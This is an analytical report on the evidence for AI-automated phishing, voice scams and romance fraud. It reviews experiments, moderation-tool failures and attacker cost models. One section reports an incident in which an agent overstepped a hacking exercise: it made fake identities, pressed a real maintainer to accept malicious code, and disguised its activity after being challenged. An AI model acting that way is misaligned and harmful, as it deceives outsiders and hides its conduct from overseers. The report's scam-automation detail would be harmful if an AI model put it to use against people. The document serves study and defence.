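Gressel and colleagues give the installation rates only as percentages. The most likely counts are ten and four, since ten installations among 22 people make 45.5%, or 46% rounded up, and four make 18.2%. The researchers call the difference significant but report no test of it.

Because each volunteer received both requests, those who installed both apps or neither reveal nothing about which partner was more persuasive. Only the others count. Let *b* be the number who installed only the agent's app and *c* the smaller number who installed only the human partner's. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be like a coin toss, and the exact two-sided *p*-value would be

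*p* = 2 × [C(*b* + *c*, 0) + C(*b* + *c*, 1) + … + C(*b* + *c*, *c*)] / 2^(*b* + *c*).

The result depends on how many people installed both apps, which the researchers do not report.

| Installed both | Only the agent's app | Only the human partner's app | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's. Some overlap is likely, since people who readily install one app will often install another. Even so, the evidence that the agent got more people to install an app is weaker than the evidence that they trusted it more.

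The two apps also differed, since the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, each with its own story. Two days before the request, the agent had mentioned helping a friend improve the productivity app, so installing it may have felt like a favour. If each partner had recommended each app to half of the volunteers, the study could have separated the effect of the partner from that of the app. The agent also mentioned that the study was about to end, and some volunteers may have thought that installing the app was one of their tasks.

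Ten of the 32 people who started the main experiment withdrew. Every volunteer had both partners, so the agent and the human partners were still compared on the same people. Gressel and colleagues say that people left for lack of time or interest, and that nobody left because of harm. But a fraudster also loses targets who lose interest, so the compliance rates among those who stayed probably overstate how often real targets would comply, for both partners. If all ten had refused both requests, the rates would have been 31% for the agent and 12.5% for the human partners.

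The human partners were recruited from the university and had six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that professional scammers would probably have done better. The volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, at least twice as many as to the human partner, so it is unclear whether they trusted the agent because it wrote better messages or because they talked to it more. The reason hardly matters to an attacker, because software can give constant attention cheaply.

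The result is harder to apply to spear phishing. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day with a stranger, and warmth counts for a lot in such a chat. Calder hasn't agreed to that, and her correspondence would be a few emails about one piece of business. She would care more about whether the facts were right, and she could phone the architect to check them. The experiment is good evidence that models from early 2025 could pass for a new friend for a week, but not that they could pass for a supplier she already knows.

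### Phone calls

In voice phishing, the system has to answer within a second or two. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues tested an early automated caller in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024). One program transcribed what the other person said, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reply, and another program spoke it.

The researchers recruited 240 people online to play the secretary of a fictitious company and gave them invented data about it. Each person received three calls and did not know that the callers were automated. In one of the calls, the system tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, or the secretary's password or social security number. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the one before. The table shows how many people gave the information away, calculated from the published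 breakdown of failed attempts.

| Instructions | Phone number | Social security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also keep confidential information from unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also examples of such information | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Also told of earlier phone attacks on the company | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

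In total, 124 people (52%) disclosed the information. A general instruction to protect confidential information made almost no difference to how many people disclosed the phone number, but disclosures fell from 17 of 20 to 8 of 20 when the instructions listed direct phone numbers as an example. However, the groups are small, and the researchers recruited them one after another instead of assigning people at random.

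After learning that the callers were automated, 197 of the 240 participants (82%) said they had recognised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 124 participants disclosed the information, at least 81 of those 197 must have done so (197 + 124 − 240). Some may have recognised the AI only in a harmless call that came after the malicious one, and others may have overestimated how early they noticed. Still, people who recognise a machine evidently don't always recognise a fraud, perhaps because honest companies use automated callers too.

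The system had trouble with timing. In a quarter of the calls, its replies took more than 2.1 seconds on average, and it interrupted people who were spelling out a password. It also handled people's doubts poorly. When one participant asked for the chief executive's name, the system made one up, and the participant ended the call. Another 48 people put the caller off, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for an email, and the system hung up. An agent that could also write emails might have continued the conversation.

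Figueiredo and colleagues had no human callers for comparison. Their participants risked nothing by giving away invented data, so the 52% is a poor estimate of how real employees would behave. The technical weaknesses reflect the technology of 2024.

More recent studies with people have mostly tested recordings. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 clips to 22 people. Two AI voices and two human speakers read the same scam scripts. The listeners told AI from human 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the AI and human voices read the same scripted hesitations. With only four voices, a different choice of speakers could have changed the result. The clips also lasted just 10 to 15 seconds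 and nobody had to answer, so the delays and interruptions that helped expose the 2024 system could not occur.

The largest study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 4,100 adults in the United States who heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls made with leading voice models. The strongest predictor of whether people would comply was how persuasive the caller seemed, regardless of whether they thought it was an AI. This fits the 2024 finding that many people disclosed information to a caller they said they had recognised as automated. But participants could not ask the caller anything, so the survey did not test how the models would handle their doubts.

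Scam calls are closest to spear phishing when they imitate somebody the target knows. *It Really Worked!*, an interview study with seven pairs of relatives or friends, examines calls that use a cloned familiar voice and a trusted number. The study can show how people experience these calls, but its sample is too small to estimate how often they would succeed.

### Conversations with simulated victims

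Researchers can run thousands of conversations without deceiving anyone if a program simulates the victim. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) tested an agent against scripted programs that simulated compliant, sceptical or cautious victims. The agent divides a fraud into smaller goals, keeps track of the conversation and changes its plan when the target hesitates. Its architecture includes speech, but the tests used only text.

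Depending on the type of scam, the agent completed all its goals in 62% to 74% of conversations when it used Llama 3 70B, 54% to 64% with GPT-4 and 43% to 52% with Claude 3.7. Badhe counted a conversation as a failure if the model refused, became incoherent or made things up. The percentages therefore mainly measure whether the model kept to its role, and are weak evidence of whether a person would have given in. The percentages also don't match the description of the experiment. With 20 conversations for each scam and model, they should all be multiples of five, but they include 59% and 71%.

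Badhe also had five people rate 50 of the agent's transcripts and 50 transcripts of real scam calls on a scale from 1 to 5. The real calls scored slightly higher for persuasiveness (3.9 against 3.6) and plausibility (3.6 against 3.4). As with emails, these ratings come from onlookers rather than the caller's targets.

Simulated victims can also agree to things a real person would never do. In *From Trust to Compromise* (ACL 2026), Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues criticise earlier simulators for covering only requests for personal information within the chat. Their simulator, PhishSim, checks whether the simulated victim also acts outside the chat, such as by entering a password on a malicious site. This is a better measure of a complete attack, but the victim is still a language model, which can't check with a colleague or lose money.

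Other simulations concentrate on how a scam unfolds. *VishBox v2* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) ran 571 rounds of simulated voice phishing, and an evaluation by police experts supported the realism of the procedure. Web searches disrupted the simulated scams, which suggests that looking things up could protect real targets too. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) covers 18,648 dialogues between a model playing the scammer and a model playing the victim, and states that it does not aim to approximate real-world use. Having so many dialogues makes recurring patterns easier to find, but it can't correct for differences between simulated victims and people.

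### Messages that look harmless one at a time

Moderation tools check text for harmful content, so they might stop a model from carrying on a fraudulent conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues generated by GPT-4.1, which covered first contact and friendship but stopped before the financial fraud. The researchers checked every message separately and counted a dialogue as flagged if any message triggered the tool.

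The researchers report that the tools detected none of the scams. The tools flagged some dialogues, but the researchers judged every flag a false alarm. For example, OpenAI's tool flagged a friendly joke about somebody's awkwardness as harassment.

| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
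| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

OpenAI's tool flagged 47 romance-baiting dialogues but only one ordinary chat, which might suggest that it noticed something after all. The length of the romance-baiting dialogues is enough to explain their rate, however. At 30 to 50 messages a day, a week comes to about 280. If the tool wrongly flags a share *q* of messages, independently of one another, it flags a share

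1 − (1 − *q*)²⁸⁰

of dialogues. This equals 18.8% when *q* is just 0.07%, or one message in about 1,300.

Llama Guard's results for the tax scams show that a tool can recognise fraud when the messages contain threats and demands, but a message asking whether somebody has had lunch contains neither. OpenAI and Google designed their tools mainly to find abusive language, so the tools missed even the obvious scams.

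Messages in a business correspondence can look just as innocent, such as one asking Calder whether the scaffolding at the concert hall has come down. The fraud becomes visible only in the sequence of messages, when a new contact becomes familiar and then announces a change of bank details. A detector therefore has to read the whole thread. Tewari and colleagues built one called PhishGate, which estimates the risk of a conversation as it develops and runs extra checks in ambiguous cases. In tests with four language models, it recognised phishing dialogues better than an existing real-time method, but the researchers describe this kind of defence as brittle as well as promising.

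### What is known about email replies

Some of the best evidence on automated correspondence outside the laboratory comes from scambaiting, in which defenders pose as victims to waste fraudsters' time or gather information. *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT* (2023) describes a month-long experiment that randomly assigned approaches from email fraudsters to one of three systems, two based on ChatGPT and one that used templates. In *Victim as a Service* (2025), Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues automated long-term chats with real online scammers. Their system had to satisfy or evade the milestones that scammers set for their victims. In the email system evaluated in *Send to which account?* (2025), the model suggested replies and people approved them.

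These systems show that models can correspond with strangers who have not agreed to take part in a study. But a fraudster hopes to make money from the exchange and so has a reason to overlook an odd reply, whereas Calder has no such reason. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), what happens when attackers automate their replies too is largely unexplored.

In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the agent sent its text messages without human approval. Staff reviewed the chats twice a day for signs of distress and could have stopped them. People had written the identities and the agenda, which also set the day of the request. The agent therefore handled memory, doubts and most of the consistency by itself, but did not have to decide when to make the request.

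The phone calls in the 2024 experiment also ran unattended after people supplied the number, the target's name, the caller's identity and the goal. Criminals now have similar tools, according to KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks*. Neither experiment required the system to obtain its own accounts or phone numbers, so neither conversation was self-directed.

None of these studies tested whether an agent can answer employees who reply to a spear-phishing email. The field experiments on AI-written emails measured clicks. Three of 28 people wrote back to Maroni's system and got no answer.

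A company could fill this gap during its regular phishing training by randomly assigning each reply to an agent or an experienced person. It would need about 43 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 46% against 18%. If employees replied as often as Maroni's volunteers, that would take about 800 emails in total. Employees would also need to be free to phone the supposed sender, since Calder would probably settle her doubts that way.

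## Adjusting the campaign to what happens

If Ruth Calder doesn't answer the email, the attacker could reword it, check which emails worked on other finance managers, or approach her through a colleague. These responses need different abilities, although descriptions of automated phishing tend to call them all adaptation. Evidence that an agent can do one is therefore weak evidence that it can do the others.

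### Three kinds of adaptation

In rewriting after criticism, a person or a second model objects to something in the draft, and the writing model revises it before the email goes out. To show that this helps, researchers would have to send the original to some people and the revision to others, chosen at random, because a critic's approval doesn't show whether recipients will click.

Learning across a campaign means using earlier targets' responses to change what later targets receive. Showing that this raises the click rate would require comparing a system that learns with one that doesn't, run at the same time on similar people. A rise from one month to the next is not enough evidence, because the targets and the filters may also have changed.

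Changing the plan means responding to an obstacle, such as a blocked account, by trying a different approach. Adapting within one conversation is a small version of this. The best evidence is a full record of the run, including what went wrong, what the agent did next and whether a person helped. A single well-documented case can show that an agent can change its plan, but not how often it succeeds.

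### Whether a model can be the critic

In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, two researchers reviewed one group of AI-written emails and revised about half of them, which did not measurably increase clicks. A model could easily replace these reviewers. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rate emails from 0 to 100 on several qualities, and suggests that such ratings could speed up the choice of templates and reduce the need for people. The team did not test this by sending emails chosen that way.

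The ratings give some reason for doubt. Claude rated most of the AI-written emails as relevant and well written, so those ratings do little to distinguish one email from another. The two models also disagreed about how suspicious the emails were.

| Emails | Average suspicion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average suspicion, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, sent to the participants | 83 | 32 |
| Ordinary phishing | 76 | 63 |

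More than half of the participants clicked on the AI-written emails. A system with Claude as its critic would have rejected emails that worked, while GPT-4o's ratings were closer to how people reacted. Newer models may be better critics, but an attacker can only tell which to trust by comparing their ratings with real responses.

### A feedback loop without a result

The tool that Heiding and colleagues built is supposed to learn from those responses. They describe the loop for revising templates and a similar one for reconnaissance, but report no results for either. Their experiment was also poorly suited to testing the loops, because a fair comparison of four groups requires keeping the emails in each group the same throughout.

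The paper's discussion nevertheless lists rapid testing and refinement among the attackers' advantages. This is plausible, but the study provides no evidence for it.

### Why clicks teach slowly

Suppose an attacker has two versions of an email, and the true click rates are 10% and 12%. To detect the difference reliably, each version has to go to

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

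people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the click rates. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84, so

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,840.

Both versions together would need about 7,680 recipients, almost as many as the 7,741 employees of the university where Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment. Detecting a larger difference would take far fewer recipients.

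| Click rates | Messages per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,840 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |

A fraudster can continue with whichever version got more clicks, without having to meet scientific standards. This picks the better version about two times in three after 100 messages of each, and four times in five after about 350 of each. But choosing after 100 messages of each raises the expected click rate by only about a third of a percentage point compared with choosing at random.

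Meanwhile, the sender becomes easier to notice. Heiding and colleagues cite an industry estimate that spam filters typically flag a domain after about 100 emails, so the full test would need about 77 domains. Changing domains can also affect whether the emails arrive, which makes the click rates harder to compare. If 1% of recipients reported the email, the test would produce about 77 reports, starting early on. Spreading the messages over hundreds of organisations makes an attacker harder to notice, but an attacker interested only in Calder's orchestra will never get enough clicks for the test.

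Learning from payments instead of clicks would take far longer. If one click in 40 led to a payment, 0.25% of recipients would pay with one version and 0.30% with the other, and telling the two apart would take about 172,000 messages of each.

An LLM agent could learn much faster from written replies than from clicks. Some replies to Maroni's system pointed out a wrong name or interest, and an agent would have known from them what to correct. A missing click can have many causes, from a spam filter to a holiday.

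### Practising on simulated people

An attacker could also practise on models that play the recipients, which is cheap and alerts nobody. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated the email traffic of 149 Enron employees. Each employee was played by an LLM agent that had a role and a history of real correspondence, and could reply to an email, start a new exchange or do nothing. The researchers then turned some agents into attackers in control of colleagues' accounts, able to draw on recent correspondence and choose targets by who knew whom. Several coordinated accounts usually did better than one.

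That is unsurprising, since a request seems more credible when a second colleague supports it. But these attackers started inside the company, with real accounts and access to past emails, so the result is weak evidence about a stranger writing to Calder from an unknown address. It is also about coordination, which can work without any learning from failed attempts.

Getting the simulated employees to behave like real ones was difficult. Given only their roles and histories, they soon stopped starting conversations and the traffic died out. Their error in reciprocity, the share of connections in which both people write to each other, was 0.44, compared with 0.17 for a network rewired at random. Miao and colleagues revived the traffic by having a tenth of the employees send real messages from the archive. The other employees then wrote too much, which the researchers suspect is a side effect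 of training models to be helpful.

The remedy was to control when each agent became active, using a formula called a Hawkes process. In its simplest form, an agent's rate of activity at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ(*t*) + Σ αβ e^(−β(*t* − *t*ₖ)),

where μ(*t*) is the usual rate for that hour of the week. The sum runs over the agent's earlier activity at times *t*ₖ. Each earlier event raises the rate by an amount that depends on α and fades at a speed set by β, which reproduces the way people answer several emails in a row and then stop. This reduced the error in reciprocity from 0.31 with a fixed schedule to 0.11. The traffic became more realistic, but realistic traffic doesn't mean that simulated employees fall for fraud as often as real ones.

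Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, expresses the attacker's learning mathematically. In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other responds. Here an LLM sender writes a message and an LLM recipient reacts to it. The sender doesn't know how the recipient reasons, so it works with a conjecture, which assigns a probability to each possible response. It then chooses the instruction *x* with the highest expected payoff,

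Σₘ γ(*m* | *x*) Σ_d μ(*d* | *m*) *u*(*m*, *d*),

where γ(*m* | *x*) is the probability that the instruction produces message *m*, μ(*d* | *m*) is the conjectured probability of response *d*, and *u* is the payoff to the sender. The game is in equilibrium when no other instruction promises more and no other conjecture available to the sender fits the recipient's actual behaviour better.

The best available conjecture can still be wrong. If the sender's conjectures allow for clicking, ignoring and reporting but not for phoning the architect, none of them describes Calder. The sender also has to estimate her behaviour from her observed responses, and clicks provide little information per message. Zhu illustrates the model with spear phishing between two LLMs, which shows how the reasoning could work but does not test how well it works against people.

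Success against simulated recipients may fail to carry over to real people for other reasons too. A model reads the whole email and faces no consequences, while Calder may skim it between meetings. If the sender and the simulated recipient are built on similar models, they may also rate the same arguments as convincing. The longer a system practises, the more it risks learning the quirks of the simulation. A convincing study would have a system practise on models, then randomly assign real people to receive emails it wrote before or after the practice.

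### Improvisation during a security test

The clearest evidence that agents change their plans comes from a test unrelated to phishing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately made the conditions permissive. The agents had internet access, the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, and the instructions did not forbid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means.

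In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

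Nobody had told the agent to do any of this. It chose its targets, obtained its own accounts and reacted to an objection. In the phishing experiments, people supplied the accounts. The equivalent for Calder would be an agent that invents a second consultant to vouch for the first one's invoice. But this was one run, and the deception failed.

Another incident resembled learning across a campaign. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and agents in later runs found and used them. This saved the later agents some set-up work, but nobody measured whether it made them more successful.

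Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the main case for AISI with simulated tools and no internet access. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When the summary also included a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It often justified the attack by stating, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated.

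The agent changed its tactics readily but kept a false assumption. In a phishing campaign, an agent with the same failing could try one sender after another without rechecking whether the Ruth Calder in its profile is the finance manager or the marathon runner.

The team also created 100 simulated exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1%. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to open an account. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

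These percentages measure how often a model attempted an attack nobody had asked for, not how many real maintainers would have been deceived. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Newer Claude models often suspected they were taking an alignment test, which may explain part of their restraint.

### How long an agent can work alone

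METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Heiding and colleagues needed only about 34 minutes to research one person and write the email by hand.

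But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are also self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. A faulty program often produces an error message within seconds, but Calder may take four days to reply, and the agent can't tell from her silence what went wrong. The horizon also measures human working time, so it doesn't show how well an agent would manage a correspondence that takes ten minutes of work a day for three weeks. The horizon is good evidence that agents can handle the amount of technical work in a campaign, but much weaker evidence that they can judge how a target is reacting.

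### The degree of automation reached

In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, people read and corrected the drafts. A model could criticise and revise emails on its own, but none of the field experiments tested whether this brings more clicks.

Their tool is designed to learn across a campaign unattended, but in practice this kind of adaptation was at most assisted. Their emails improved between 2023 and 2024 because people chose a newer model and rewrote the instructions.

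Changing the plan is the most automated kind of adjustment. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 found a new route, created its own accounts and responded to a setback, all without human help. However, people had set up the exercise and given the agent its tools, and practical barriers stopped many similar attempts in simulation. Criminals also use agents that troubleshoot technical failures, but these agents may still be unable to regain the trust of a suspicious target.

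## Turning a response into money, and what automation saves

The attacker gains nothing from Ruth Calder's click alone. She still has to enter a password, open a file or agree to a payment, and the attacker then has to turn her mistake into money that nobody can take back. How much automation is worth to a criminal therefore depends on these later steps. People still do much of the work in them, and the experiments on AI-written emails did not test them.

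### From a click to money

Suppose the link leads to an imitation of the orchestra's online bank. Calder may notice something odd and close the page. If she enters her password, the bank may ask for a second proof of identity or block a sign-in from an unfamiliar computer. If the attacker gets in, a large payment may need a colleague's approval. Other attacks, such as selling the password or sending false invoices from her mailbox, can also fail at several points.

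For *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), Oest, Zhang and colleagues recorded a year of visits to phishing pages, including 4.8 million by victims. At least 7.42% of visitors gave away their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after the visit. The researchers could trace only people who had an account with the company the pages imitated, so the rate leaves out visitors who had nothing there to steal. It also counts fraudulent transactions whether or not the criminals kept the money.

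Keeping the money is difficult because banks can reverse transfers. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, point out that US rules guarantee consumers their money back if somebody steals their bank password. Thieves therefore rely on mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on in a form that banks can't reverse. When the bank cancels the first transfer, the mule has to cover the loss. *Phishing and Money Mules* concludes that the bottleneck in online fraud is recruiting mules, not stealing passwords. If that is right, a tool that doubles the number of stolen passwords adds little to a criminal's income unless the number of mules grows too.

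The argument is weaker for some frauds. The guarantee protects consumers, not organisations such as Calder's orchestra, and Calder might approve the payment herself. Criminals can also take payment in cryptocurrency, which banks cannot reverse. An agent could conceivably recruit mules, since recruiting also involves persuading people by message, but none of the experiments described here tested that.

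An attacker can lose the stolen money even after the bank transfer is completed. Under IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, an FBI team sends the details of a fraudulent transfer to the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026) reports that the team froze $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted theft in 2025, or 58%. The share frozen across all fraudulent transfers is probably much lower, because the team handles only cases that victims report and that meet its criteria.

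### Who takes the money in a scam compound

Besides running their texting experiment, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 romance-baiting insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

The work has three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers and select those who have money and seem easy to manipulate. They then befriend them over weeks or months. Once a victim trusts them, they hand the conversation to senior staff, who persuade the victim to invest on a fake trading platform. The platform shows invented profits, and the victim can often withdraw a small sum at first. If the victim tries to withdraw more, the scammers demand invented fees or freeze the account.

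In one division in Myanmar with about 300 people, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building. The remaining 13%, or about 40 people, extracted the money, but they also managed the operation, laundered the proceeds and ran the technical systems. In their summary, Gressel and colleagues apply the 87% to scam labour in general, although it comes from this division alone. The hand-over to senior staff is better documented, since 127 of the 145 insiders described it.

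The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies from the chat history, then copied the result into the conversation. Under the four degrees of automation, this is assisted work. Fewer than 35% described attempts to automate more, such as having one worker run several AI-written chats at once. Some operations used bots to send the first greeting. Nobody reported an operation that had fully automated the trust-building or the whole fraud.

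Insiders named cost as the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to models. An AI-written email costs a few cents, but a conversation that lasts for months needs thousands of replies, and a model has to process some of the history again for each one. The labour is cheap because the gangs threaten workers with violence and keep them in debt. The researchers give no figures for either cost, so the comparison is hard to check. Falling model prices or more police raids could reverse it.

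The interviews are good evidence of how forced-labour compounds operate, but weaker evidence that nobody has automated the fraud. The researchers found many of the insiders through aid organisations and survivor networks, and a fully automated operation would have no trafficked workers who could escape and describe it.

### Whether people will keep the last step

Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep extracting the money even if agents take over the earlier stages. They argue that a mistake in this short last stage can waste weeks of work, and that the stage requires improvisation, attention to the victim's emotions and quick answers to objections. Somebody also has to run the fake platform and launder the money.

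The cost of mistakes is a good reason to keep people for now. Let *L* be the labour that automation saves per victim, *V* the amount the gang expects to take from a victim who pays, and *d* the drop in the chance that the victim pays. Automating the last stage is worthwhile only if

*L* > *d* × *V*.

For example, a specialist might spend 20 hours on a victim at $10 an hour, with $50,000 at stake. Automating that work would save $200, which is worthwhile only if the chance of payment falls by less than 0.4 percentage points. But losing a stranger in the first stage costs almost nothing, because that person might never have replied.

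The same calculation favours the agent if it outperforms the specialist, because *d* is then negative. In the texting experiment, the agent persuaded more people to install an app than the human partners did. Installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings, so the result doesn't show that an agent could get the money, but it weakens the argument that reading emotions and improvising require a person. Most of the insiders had also handed over their victims before this stage, and one said they didn't know how the gang took the money.

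Running the platform is an even weaker reason to keep people involved, since it is ordinary software. One trafficking survivor had heard that a copy cost a little over $200. Laundering is more likely to keep people involved, because it depends on accounts and accomplices rather than conversational skill.

As long as people do the last stage, they limit the size of the operation. If the division in Myanmar automated everything done by the 87%, a workforce of the same size could handle at most about 7.7 times as many victims (1/0.13). The limit may be higher, because some of the 13% manage workers whom the agents would replace.

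Persuasion matters less at the last step when the target is someone like Calder, whose job includes paying invoices. The request might be a single email with new bank details, which the agent that wrote the earlier emails could also write. The attacker would still need an account to receive the money.

### A cost model for AI phishing

Heiding and colleagues estimated how much automation is worth to an attacker. In their model, the expected profit from one message is

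*m* × *p* × *q* − *C* − *wt*,

where *m* is the payoff from a successful attack, *p* the click rate and *q* the conversion rate. *C* is the fixed cost of a message, *w* the hourly wage and *t* the working time in hours. The wage counts even for attackers who work for themselves, because they could have earned money elsewhere in that time.

In the middle case for the fully automated emails, the payoff is $136, the click rate 53.8% and the conversion rate 2.35%. The expected income from a message is

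$136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 ≈ $1.72.

Running the models and replacing blocked domains costs $0.05. A minute of labour costs about $0.04 at $2.25 an hour, the researchers' estimate of the global average wage. This leaves a profit of about $1.63 per message.

The attacker also has to build the tool. The researchers value their 260 hours of development at $62 an hour, the average wage of a machine learning engineer, for a total of $16,120. Dividing this by the profit per message gives a break-even point of about 9,900 targets. By then the attacker would have carried out about 125 thefts, and each one needs somewhere to send the money.

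At the 10% click rate Czybik and colleagues measured, expected income falls to $0.32 and profit to $0.23, and the break-even point rises to about 69,000 targets. A fivefold drop in the click rate cuts profit sevenfold because costs stay the same.

The table shows how many targets are needed to recover the development cost. The first, second and fourth conversion rates come from the model, and 7.42% is the rate Oest and colleagues measured for real phishing pages.

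| Conversion rate | Targets at a 53.8% click rate | Targets at a 10% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 45,860 | No break-even |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 69,000 |
| 7.42% | about 3,000 | about 17,500 |
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,300 |

With a 10% click rate and a 0.6% conversion rate, a message brings in 8.2 cents and costs 8.75 cents, so sending more messages increases the loss.

### How far to trust the inputs

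Heiding and colleagues found no credible conversion rates for phishing, so they used marketing data on the share of website visitors who become customers. The median across industries is 2.35%, with a low of 0.6% for real estate and a high of 7.9% for food and drink. They acknowledge that phishing could convert more people if those who fall for an email are easy to deceive again, or fewer if people become suspicious after clicking. The measured rate of 7.42% suggests that the high figure is realistic for fake pages aimed at a company's existing customers. It is weaker evidence for an email about a research project, because the recipient may have no account that the attacker can use.

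Conversion can also be far lower when a campaign reaches people indiscriminately. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) describes a 2008 study in which 350 million spam emails for medicines led to 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million emails, compared with one gain for every 79 emails in the middle case of the phishing model. The spam brought in only $2,731.88, but the researchers estimated that the whole network could earn about $3.5 million a year, since sending more spam cost very little.

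The $136 payoff is an average from an industry web page and covers attacks as different as password theft and ransomware. Heiding and colleagues call it conservative and suggest a range from $10 to more than $10,000. With the other inputs of the middle case unchanged, the break-even point is about 414,000 targets at a payoff of $10 and 128 at $10,000. The model also assumes that the payoff is unrelated to the chance of success, although people who control large sums may be better protected.

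The model's $136 payoff is far too low for business email compromise. IC3 (2026) received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, and Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* puts the losses at $3.046 billion. The average is about $123,000 per complaint, roughly 900 times the model's figure. The true payoff may be much smaller, because victims are probably more likely to report large losses and a victim's loss is not the same as the criminal's gain. Even so, the model describes attacks on ordinary consumers better than an attack on Calder.

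The labour costs exaggerate the advantage of AI over people. The model includes 30 minutes of labour for every human expert email and 15 minutes for every control email, but in the experiment everyone in each of these groups received the same email. An attacker who writes one email and sends it to everybody has almost no labour cost per message. At the middle conversion rate, the control email would then earn about $0.36 per message and the expert email $1.72, without a tool that costs $16,120. AI has an advantage only when the targets are too varied for one email to suit them all.

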